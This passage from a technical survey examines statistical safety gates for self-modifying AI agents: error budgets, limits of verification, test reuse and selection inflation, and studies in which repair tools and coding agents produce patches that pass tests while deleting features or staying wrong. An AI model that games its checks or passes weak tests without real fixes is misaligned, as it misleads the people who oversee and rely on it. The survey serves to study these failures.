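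*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate in SEA, a larger architecture for self-modifying agents. SEA runs the current and candidate versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain, and subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards. An edit passes if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Unless that tolerance is zero, the gate can still allow bio-creep.

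Sengupta also changes the spending schedule to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39.$$

This starts close to $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ but falls more slowly, so the thousandth test gets about six times as large a share. The constant $Z$ makes the shares add up to exactly $\delta$. If $Z$ were replaced by 2, which may seem a natural choice, they would add up to about $1.69\,\delta$.

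When Sengupta tested this gate alone on 52 SWE-bench tasks, it accepted no edits. The agent still solved 36 tasks, while a control run with effectively the same configuration solved 29. A developer who looked only at the scores might have credited the gate with seven extra tasks that were due to chance. Sengupta left the gate out of the test of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other main components together. The experiments therefore do not show whether the gate can pick out good edits. Sengupta also does not prove that the guarantee holds when the agent's own changes affect the data used to judge it.

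A developer can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that are errors, instead of the chance of making any error at all. At a 5% limit, an agent with 100 accepted changes might have about five bad ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) notes that guarding against any error is generally more conservative. Its method, which controls another error rate across rounds, achieved higher final scores than the Statistical Gödel Machine and *PACE* in its experiments. A few errors may be acceptable where later changes can make up for them, but not where an error could violate a safety constraint.

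### Whether improvement can continue under bounded risk

Since an endless series of tests has to share a finite error budget, the later tests become extremely strict. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that for a large class of gates this strictness eventually nearly stops improvement.

Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th candidate if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two conditions:

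$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

Under the first, the expected number of unsafe acceptances stays finite however long the system runs. Under the second, a supply of safe candidates would lead to an unlimited number of acceptances.

The argument concerns gates that measure some features of a candidate and accept it if they fall in a certain region. If safe and unsafe candidates overlap, any region that contains some of the safe ones also contains some of the unsafe ones. When the developer shrinks the region to keep out unsafe candidates, the gate loses safe ones too. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, turns this into

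$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $C$ depends on how different the two distributions are. Suppose the developer lowers the risk according to $\delta_n = c/n^p$ with $p > 1$, which keeps its sum finite. The true positive rates then add up to at most a multiple of $\sum n^{-p\beta}$. This is also finite if $p\beta > 1$, and under Scrivens's assumptions it is possible to choose $\beta$ close enough to 1. The gate can then meet the first condition only by failing the second.

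The effect is easiest to see with normal distributions. Suppose the gate measures one quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 for unsafe candidates and 1 for safe ones. Scrivens calls this distance the separation. The best possible gate then has

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\delta) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + 1\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gate accepts 5% of unsafe candidates, it can accept 26% of safe ones. If it accepts only one unsafe candidate in a million, it can accept about 0.009% of safe ones.

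Over $N$ steps with a total risk budget $B$, the best plan is to give every step the same share. The true positive rates then add up to at most

$$U^*(N, B) = N \cdot \mathrm{TPR}(B/N).$$

With $B = 1$, this ceiling is about 9 acceptances in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. The last hundredfold increase in steps raises the ceiling less than threefold.

These figures are generous because they are calculated for the case where every candidate is safe, and any unsafe candidates would leave fewer good ones to accept. A budget of $B = 1$ would also allow about a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe candidate if all million were unsafe. With $B = 0.05$, the same formula allows only about eight acceptances in a million steps.

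### How far the argument reaches

The ceiling depends heavily on the separation, which in turn depends on how much evidence the gate collects. If each decision rests on $m$ independent measurements of the same kind, averaging them multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{m}$. Scrivens's formula then gives very different ceilings for a million steps with $B = 1$:

| Measurements per decision | Separation | Ceiling on acceptances |
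|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | about 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | about 39,800 |
| 25 | 5 | about 597,000 |

The near-halt therefore results from both bounding the risk and keeping the evidence for each decision fixed. Better evidence may require many measurements. Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical control systems, and raising a separation of 0.09 to 5 would take about 3,100 independent measurements per decision. Repeating the measurements cannot improve the evidence if an unsafe candidate behaves exactly like a safe one on everything the gate measures.

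As Scrivens acknowledges in the main text, the impossibility claim also fails for some schedules that decrease very slowly, such as $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$, where the best possible gate can meet both conditions. Sengupta's spending schedule has this form. In an appendix, Scrivens nevertheless claims the impossibility for every schedule with a finite sum, but the proof for the general case only gives a bound that grows with the number of steps. The finite ceiling still applies to slow schedules, so improvement could continue forever while becoming ever rarer. The ceiling grows slowly for normal distributions, but other distributions can behave differently.

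Scrivens also assumes that changes come from a continuous space, like small adjustments to a model's weights. Edits to prompts and code are discrete, and Scrivens says the result may not apply to discrete changes. Most self-modifying agents so far have edited only their harness, so it is unclear how relevant the theorem is to them. Scrivens also accepts that an ordinary gate may be good enough for a short series of perhaps 100 changes.

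As an alternative, Scrivens proposes a verifier that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. For example, a controller might steer around obstacles and always stay at least a distance $m$ from them. If changing its parameters by $x$ moves its path by at most $Lx$, any change smaller than $m/L$ is safe in the scenarios considered. A gate that accepts only such changes has a false acceptance rate of zero and still accepts some safe changes. Scrivens sampled 200 changes inside this limit for a controller with 240 parameters, and all were safe.

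The verifier is sound only for a formally defined set of safe systems. In Scrivens's test on GPT-2, a small language model, "safe" meant that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A model could meet this definition and still give harmful advice. Scrivens also estimated the constant $L$ from random probes and a safety factor, so the guarantee for GPT-2 holds only if the estimate was high enough.

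The verified region is also small. For four language-model designs, Scrivens calculates that it has room for between about 2 and 12 training steps, after which the system would need to verify a new starting point. Scrivens compares 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a verifier, but the larger figure depends on the verifier continuing to accept half of all safe candidates for a million steps, which is optimistic for regions this small.

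The work is a single-author preprint, and the main experiments come from a companion preprint by the same author, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The core mathematics is standard, as Scrivens says. The trade-off the paper describes is real for a gate with fixed, ambiguous evidence, but the theorems don't fully support the conclusion that safe self-improvement requires formal verification.

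### How more evidence avoids stagnation

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result about their own kind of gate. Suppose there is a constant $C$ such that no possible set of results from any attempt is more than $C$ times as likely for the actual candidate as for a suitable useless one. A test that passes the useless candidate with probability $\alpha_k$ can then pass the actual one with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. Adding this up over all attempts gives

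$$\text{expected number of acceptances} \le C \sum_k \alpha_k \le C\delta.$$

The number of acceptances is therefore finite, and adoption eventually stops. For a gate that uses at most 512 win-or-lose comparisons per attempt, however, $C$ can be as large as $2^{512}$, which makes the bound far too large to be useful for predicting when adoption will stop.

The condition fails if the gate can collect more evidence in later attempts, because no single $C$ then works for all attempts. In the table of sample sizes, even the millionth attempt needs less than five times as many pairs as the first to give a candidate with a true gain of 0.1 an 80% chance of acceptance.

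A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.1 at most ten times. After that, any gains must be smaller, and halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. On a fixed measure, the shrinking room for improvement soon limits further modifications more than the shrinking error budget does.

### A ceiling set by permitted changes

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study what happens as an agent approaches the highest possible score. Their gate evaluates tasks the incumbent fails separately from tasks it already solves. An agent's results vary between runs, so the same task can count partly towards each group.

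Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and $D$ the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks already solved. Even if every change on the solved tasks is a loss, the overall gain is at least

$$L - (1 - Z)D.$$

An update is sure to raise the overall score if its gains on failed tasks exceed the largest loss the gate permits on solved ones. Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of its tasks and the gate permits an average change of 0.05 on the rest. The update could then lower the overall score by up to $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ through the solved tasks. To guarantee a net gain, it has to improve the failed tasks by an average of more than $0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075$, or 7.5 percentage points.

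Cai and colleagues turn this into the Two-Gate rule. The candidate's estimated gain on failed tasks must reach a threshold $\tau$, and its estimated change on solved tasks must stay within a limit, which they call $\delta$ but which is written $d$ here to keep it apart from the error budget. The rule also requires

$$\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(d + \varepsilon_D) > 0,$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the estimated failure rate and each $\varepsilon$ is a margin for error in one of the estimates. The left side is a guaranteed gain, provided the estimates are within their margins. Over a series of updates, Cai and colleagues add up the probabilities that some estimate falls outside its margin. If the total is at most 5%, the final agent is, with at least 95% probability, better than the original by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

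The rule stops working when the incumbent becomes too good. The gain on failed tasks can never exceed the distance between the current score $J$ and 1, but the rule always demands enough to cover the full permitted change. It can therefore accept an update only while

$$J < 1 - (1 - Z)d - \varepsilon_\Sigma,$$

where $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ combines the errors of estimation. If every task is simply passed or failed, a limit of $d = 0.05$ puts the ceiling at a success rate of about 95.2% with perfect estimates. With a combined error of 0.05, it falls to about 90.5%.

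Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks, and a candidate fixes half of the remaining failures and breaks nothing. This is a real gain of two points, but the Two-Gate rule with $d = 0.05$ must reject it. The rule requires a gain of more than 4.8 points to cover losses, even though this candidate caused none, and only four points are left to gain.

This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of the largest loss permitted. The second rule counts only declines, whereas the Two-Gate rule also limits improvements on solved tasks. With enough evidence, the second rule can accept the candidate in the example.

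The amount of evidence needed to accept a modification grows as the agent improves. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of candidate runs needed to tell a small improvement from a small decline grows at least in proportion to $1/(1 - J)$. The number of samples their own method uses grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1 - J)^2$. They also construct a case in which progress stops for a reason unrelated to testing, because a successful first update leaves the agent unable to propose another good one.

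Cai and colleagues studied an agent that solves data-science programming problems from the DS-1000 benchmark. To find out which problem was holding the agent back, they had a language model propose 288 changes to it, then tested every valid proposal, including those the gate had rejected, on separate tasks. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 through failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on solved ones. About a third of the proposals met this target, but the gate had accepted only two.

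The one-third figure has wide uncertainty because it rests on three runs per task. A permitted change of 0.50 is also so large that meeting the target guarantees an overall improvement only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. One rejected proposal gives clearer evidence. Its estimated gain on failed tasks was 14.6 points, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound was 3.8 points, short of the required five. Fresh runs on the separate tasks showed an overall gain of at least 5.6 points with 95% confidence, so the gate had probably rejected a real improvement for lack of evidence.

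## What happens when the same tests are used many times

The Statistical Gödel Machine draws new tasks for every decision, but most gates run each candidate on the same few dozen or few hundred cases, because good test cases are expensive to make. Reuse makes the scores less trustworthy, even if every test is sound and nobody tries to cheat.

### How selection inflates scores

Suppose an incumbent solves half the items in a 200-item benchmark, and an agent proposes 100 changes that make no difference to its real ability. If the candidates' results are independent, each score has a standard deviation of

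$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 59%. A developer who adopts it will record a gain of 9 points that doesn't exist.

This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 5 points for 10 candidates to 11 or 12 for 1,000. Making the benchmark four times as large halves it. It is also smaller when the candidates are lightly edited copies of the incumbent, because they pass and fail mostly the same items. If each candidate's results differ from the incumbent's on 10% of the items, with gains and losses equally likely, the best of 100 candidates will look about 5.6 points better than the incumbent.

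An inflated score can also cause false rejections. Suppose the developer keeps 59% as the score to beat, and a later candidate's true success rate on such items is 55%. This is a real improvement of 5 points, but the candidate has only about a one in seven chance of scoring above 59%.

### When proposals depend on earlier results

The calculation assumes that the agent would have proposed the same 100 changes whatever the scores were. But a self-modifying agent usually looks at earlier results before deciding what to try next, which can inflate scores much more.

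*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine learning competition. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A participant submits many lists of random answers, discards every list that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the rest. Each remaining list is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 200 questions and 100 random lists, the vote will get about 65% right, compared with 59% for the best single list. With 1,000 lists it will get almost 90%, but on any other questions it would still get 50%.

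Self-Harness merges all the edits that pass its gate in a round. If some of them passed by luck, merging them combines their lucky advantages, much as in the artificial example of an agent that guesses at random.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect with an ordinary-looking analysis. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. A developer comparing the two scores to check for overfitting would have found nothing wrong, because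 the analyst had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

### Fresh tests and the reusable holdout

Fresh cases for every decision avoid the problem, but the number of cases then grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse a holdout set safely. The developer can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, such as how often a candidate succeeds, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns the training answer. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer, also with noise, and deducts one from an "overfitting budget". When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

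The developer therefore learns very little about the holdout set unless the training set is misleading. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth, even if the developer bases each question on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them draw on the budget.

The guarantee requires a lot of data at the scale of a typical gate. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% chance of any error and an overfitting budget of ten, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Fresh tests for all 100 questions would take only about 166,000. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the settings in their proof for direct use. In their experiment, looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 holdout examples, and in a second experiment the method still found a good classifier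 when 20 of the attributes carried real information. These results are encouraging, but a developer who uses the looser settings relies on them rather than on the theorem.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts what a leaderboard reveals. It compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. The random-guessing attack then fails, because the participant can no longer tell which of the unsuccessful lists scored slightly above average.

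The proof works by counting. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a step of 0.05 at most about 20 times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of feedback. Each sequence leads the participant to one particular next submission, and the union bound covers all of them. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

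whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

With a step of 5 points, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 40,000 test cases to keep the published best score within 10 points of the true best score after 100 submissions, with 95% probability. For 10,000 submissions, it requires only about 61,000. In exchange, the developer gets no information about small improvements or about candidates that do not set a record. The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A system that runs many lineages of agents, each with its own record score, could have the same problem if the lineages share results.

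Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It accepts a new record that beats the old one by more than one standard error in a paired comparison. They call this test "primarily heuristic" because it does not correct for repeated use.

### How many labels a series of updates needs

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) applies the counting argument to a gate. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically testing every change that programmers submit to a shared project, and the paper extends it to models whose accuracy a developer can only estimate. The developer writes down a condition, such as "at least two points more accurate than the old model", with an error tolerance, a required reliability and the number of updates to test. The system calculates how many labelled examples this takes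 and raises an alarm when the test set has reached its limit.

If the developer sees only whether each update passed, then $H$ updates can produce at most $2^H$ sequences of results. For a simple condition on the new model's accuracy, the number of examples needed is

$$n = \frac{\ln(2^H/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. If the developer sees no results until the end, $H$ replaces $2^H$. The table gives the requirements for 32 updates with 99.99% reliability.

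| Condition | Tolerance | Results hidden | Pass or fail shown each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's accuracy is above a fixed level | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| New model's accuracy is above a fixed level | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| New model beats the old one by a set amount | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| New model beats the old one by a set amount | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

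For the first row, using a fresh test set for every update would take about 81,000 examples, so reusing a test set requires far fewer examples when the feedback is only pass or fail.

A third option is to show the results but replace the test set as soon as an update passes. Until then the developer has seen only failures, so there are only $H$ possible histories, and the smaller numbers in the "hidden" column are enough. Each adopted update requires a new test set, so this option suits a gate that rejects most candidates.

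Renggli and colleagues reduce the requirements further when the two models rarely disagree. If the models' predictions differ on at most 10% of examples, a comparison to within 1 point takes about 67,000 examples instead of 641,684. The developer also needs to label only the examples on which the models disagree, or about 2,200 per update. Labeling fewer examples helps most when labels take more resources to get than predictions, but for an agent, running the task often takes most of the resources.

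Most agent benchmarks are far too small for these guarantees to be useful. With the basic formula and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 32 comparisons between old and new versions would have a tolerance of about 36 points. This is a worst-case figure, and reusing the tests may do much less harm in practice.

### Better harnesses or just more attempts

An agent that revises its harness over several rounds also gets several attempts at the same tasks, so a higher score may come from the extra attempts rather than a better harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated these two effects on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave each method a budget of five rounds or attempts per task and averaged the results over three language models. Their example of harness evolution was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE).

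When the agent could not see any test results, the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks in one attempt. When the model made five attempts with the same harness and chose the best, it solved 72.3%. The evolved harness solved 67.4%, slightly less than the original.

When the agent could use the tests, one attempt with the original harness solved 67.6% of tasks, the evolved harness solved 69.7%, and five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%. The comparison with five attempts is somewhat unfair because the tests were used to pick a successful one. If a task also counts as solved when any attempt during harness evolution succeeded, the figure for evolution rises to 79.0%, still below 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit of evolution therefore came from repeated attempts.

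Wang, Zhu and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them with 10 more, and tested the winners on 34 others. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. With so few tasks, a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

They did find clear gains in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, letting the agent revise its harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 under the same limit on actions. The agent adapted to each game separately, so the result shows that harness changes can help more than extra attempts, but it doesn't show that the changes carry over to new tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports near-perfect scores on unseen tasks from two simple game collections. At least one is a "best-test" score, and if that means the highest score among several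 versions on the test tasks, selection may have inflated it.

### Validation, transfer and replay

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that measures self-modifying agents on several sets of tasks during and after a series of updates. In the main experiment, agents learned from 80 tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The researchers used 35 separate validation tasks to choose which version to report, then tested that version on 55 unseen tasks of the same kinds and 80 from different subjects.

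| Method | What it changes | Validation | Similar unseen tasks | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | The whole harness | +17.1 | +9.1 | +6.3 |
| ACE | A stored collection of strategies | +2.9 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| TF-GRPO | Lessons from comparing groups of attempts | +17.1 | +3.6 | −2.5 |

AHE and TF-GRPO had identical gains on the validation tasks, so a gate based on those tasks could not have distinguished between them. Only AHE kept about half of its gain on similar unseen tasks, and TF-GRPO got slightly worse on different subjects. However, 17.1 points on the validation set is only six tasks, and the 2.5-point loss is only two tasks. In four runs of AHE, the agent's validation score before any updates ranged from 37.1% to 42.9%. The table supports the claim that validation gains overstate later gains, but it is weak evidence about which method is best.

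Zheng and colleagues also reran the 80 training tasks as AHE changed its harness. The agent solved 34 at the start, 6 after the fourth of five passes through the tasks, and 43 at the end. A faulty edit to the code that constructs messages caused the drop, and a later edit repaired it. By the end, the agent solved 13 tasks it had failed at the start and failed 4 it had solved.

This experiment had no gate to block updates, but one that replayed old tasks would easily have caught the faulty version. Overused tests can still detect damage, because reuse tends to raise scores. Luck or overfitting may explain a high score on familiar tasks, but would not easily explain a fall from 34 to 6.

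### Predicting the quality of descendants

An agent's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to whether a search should modify that agent next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's score predicted the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Even at a correlation of 0.44, an agent's score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

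The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's promise from the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants. When the researchers checked this estimate, they left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid circularity. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.63 when they gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not much better than 0.44.

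Part of the weakness of individual scores probably comes from testing each agent on few tasks, which makes the scores noisy. Pooling reduces this noise. The target is also flawed, because with noisy scores the best of many descendants will look better than the best of a few. The new search produced an agent that solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

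A larger run gives better evidence about reuse. After 8,000 evaluations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 61.4%, up from 53.2% for the starting agent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. The gain on these unused tasks was about two thirds of the 8.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

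### Why heavy reuse is sometimes harmless

Machine learning researchers have reused some test sets for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test cases, and a hidden set of 8,400 determined the final ranking. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public cases than on the hidden ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Two 2019 studies, by Recht et al. and Roelofs et al., also reported little overfitting from repeated use of popular benchmarks, including image benchmarks.

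A possible explanation from Blum and Hardt is that participants who use the test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best behave as if the Ladder were in place. The leading submissions also made mostly the same mistakes, so their scores were less likely to differ by chance.

This reassurance probably doesn't extend to agents that read their own test logs. A Kaggle participant learns one number per submission, and the teams in this competition averaged about nine submissions each. A self-modifying agent may go through hundreds of versions and see which tasks failed, what it did and the error messages, then write an edit to fix those failures. AgentDevel even gates each edit on the same development cases that prompted it.

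The counting argument also fails when a log reports the result of every test. A pass-or-fail decision conveys one bit, but such a log can convey one bit per test. The number of possible histories can then grow fast enough to cancel the benefit of adding tests, so the argument gives no guarantee at any useful tolerance, however large the suite is.

Such agents don't always overfit badly. The share of the gain that carried over to new tasks was about two thirds for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, half or less for AHE and TF-GRPO in SEAGym, and nothing measurable in the harness-evolution study. The search that generalised best also used by far the most tasks, but the methods and models differed too, so the number of tasks may not be the reason.

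A developer can bring an agent closer to the conditions of the Kaggle competition by separating the tests it learns from and the tests used to judge it. The agent can read full logs from the first set but receives only an accept or reject decision from the second. The developer still has to replace the second set eventually, and the rule in *ease.ml/ci* of replacing it after each accepted change is a cautious schedule.

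## Faults that incomplete tests let through

The search tool that skipped one user's settings folder got past its gate because nobody had tested it on an input that triggered the fault. A fault can also get through when a test triggers it but checks the wrong property. If the new tool returned the right files and also copied their contents into a public log, a test that compares lists of file names would still pass.

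Other faults appear only when several parts of a system run together. Suppose a later update adds a clean-up routine that deletes any folder where the search tool finds nothing. The tool and the routine might each pass every test, but together they would delete the user's settings. More test cases help with untried inputs but not with a property that no case checks, so developers need to know which kind of gap a test suite has.

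### Repair programs that deleted features

Some of the clearest evidence about inputs that tests don't try and properties they don't check comes from automatic program repair, which used a simple version of this gate long before language models could write useful code. A repair program such as GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It makes many small edits, deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, and accepts an edit once every test passes.

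GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind that result and found only five correct patches, which fixed two of the bugs.

Of the 414 patches, 304 gave wrong results on inputs already in the test suite. The tests did not properly check those results. For the image-file library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals success. A program can produce a ruined image and still end with that code. For the programming language PHP, the test script ran on the patched version of PHP, and the gate could count a crash of that script as a success.

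The other 110 patches produced the right results on every test, but 105 of them were wrong in ways that the suite had no inputs to expose. According to Qi and colleagues, 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) sometimes raised a false alarm. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

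Qi and colleagues wrote a repair program called Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much deletion alone could achieve. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

A human programmer might have done well with the same weak tests, because a programmer knows what the feature is for and wants to fix it. A search that only has to pass the tests will accept a deletion if that is the easiest passing edit to find. How much a pass is worth therefore depends on where the candidates come from. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposed candidates that are correct and $f$ the share of wrong candidates that pass the tests. If correct candidates always pass, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

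$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose the tests pass every correct proposal and one in ten wrong ones. If half of the proposals are correct, 91% of the accepted ones will be correct. If only 1% of the proposals are correct, the figure falls to 9%. As a self-modifying agent runs out of easy improvements, a smaller share of its proposals may be correct, so a larger share of the changes it accepts would be wrong even if its tests stay the same.

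When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts and added cases that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more test cases, it produced no patches. The stronger tests kept wrong patches from being accepted but did not enable GenProg to find correct ones.

### How much a passing patch can break

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, another study from 2015, measured the damage that repairs did to behaviour the tests did not cover. Smith, Barr and colleagues used one test suite to guide the repairs and another to judge them. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs from an introductory programming course. The instructor had written one suite from the requirements of each assignment. The researchers built the other, mainly with a code-analysis tool, to cover every branch of a model solution.

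GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, repaired the student programs using the instructor's tests. For both tools, the median patch that passed those tests passed only 75% of the tests in the other suite. The patches did even worse when the researchers gave the tools only part of the instructor's suite.

Repair helped least when a program already passed most of the instructor's tests. On such programs, TrpAutoRepair tended to break more tests in the other suite than it fixed, and GenProg brought little improvement. The current version of a system that people use every day is usually in this position, with more working behaviour to lose than faults to repair.

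The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger software. The students' corrections also did better on the instructor's tests than on the other suite, and the repair programs did no worse than the students. Overfitting to tests is therefore not unique to automatic repair, though a program can produce overfitted patches much faster than a student.

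### Passing patches from coding agents

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but developers still judge those patches with tests written for human programmers. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 test-passing patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench misses some faults that a project's existing tests would catch, because it judges a patch using only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' other tests as well, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the agents' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In one case, an agent changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and the result apparently no longer matched Django's code for decoding it. One of Django's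 existing tests caught this, but SWE-bench did not run it.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no existing test would catch. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the developers' own patch and the relevant code, and asks for a test that one version passes and the other fails. This method, called differential testing, looks for inputs on which two versions of a program behave differently. PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches.

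One example, from the algebra library SymPy, resembles GenProg's deletions. Creating a point with whole-number coordinates could raise an error about imaginary coordinates if automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the faulty check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let through points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the fault by trying to create such a point.

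A patch can behave differently and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the problem descriptions didn't specify the relevant details. From this sample and the results of the developers' tests, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

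The same data give a rough estimate of what both methods missed. The developers' tests had shown 68 patches to be wrong, and PatchDiff flagged 45 of them, or 66%. The hand-checked sample suggests that about 74 of all the patches it flagged are wrong. If PatchDiff catches 66% of wrong patches in general, the total is

$$\frac{74}{0.66} \approx 112,$$

or about 13% of the 877 patches. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same easy faults, which seems likely.

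### Properties that a test of behaviour cannot check

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes enter it, may reject even a patch that works correctly. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five language models, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

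The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline. Even after this adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

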